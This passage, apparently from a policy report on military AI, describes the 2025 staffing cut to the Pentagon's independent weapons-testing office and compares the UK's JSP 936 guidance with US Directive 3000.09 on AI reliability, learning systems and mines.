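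The office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, which Congress created in 1983, provides much of the independent scrutiny of major American weapons. It approves test plans, assesses results and reports to Congress, so a service that wants to buy a weapon is not the only judge of whether it works. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office cut to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader, about half its previous staff, and ended its contractor support. He said the change would remove duplicated work and save more than $300 million a year.

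The cut left the directive's testing duties in place, and the armed services still run their own trials. But the office now has fewer people to question whether those trials were realistic, at a time when the Pentagon wants to field autonomous weapons quickly. Duplicated reviews take time, but a second opinion is particularly valuable for a complex weapon because so much depends on which situations the testers chose to include.

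### The British approach

The United Kingdom's Ministry of Defence published JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence*, in November 2024. It covers AI throughout British defence, from office software to weapons, and puts into practice five principles the ministry adopted in 2022. One of these, reliability, requires a system to perform as expected within acceptable limits. Staff must review and test those limits regularly, especially if the system learns over time or is used in a new setting. Defence organisations appoint senior officers responsible for AI, and project teams must assess ethical risks and keep evidence for their decisions throughout a system's life.

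JSP 936 deals more directly than the American Directive 3000.09 with components that keep learning and with distribution shift. Both policies let those responsible for each system decide what level of performance is acceptable. Directive 3000.09 covers rules-based weapons with no AI, but JSP 936 does not. The drone with a trained classifier would fall under both policies if both countries bought it. An ordinary pressure-activated mine falls under neither. British forces may not use such a mine against people, because the United Kingdom remains a party to the Ottawa Convention.
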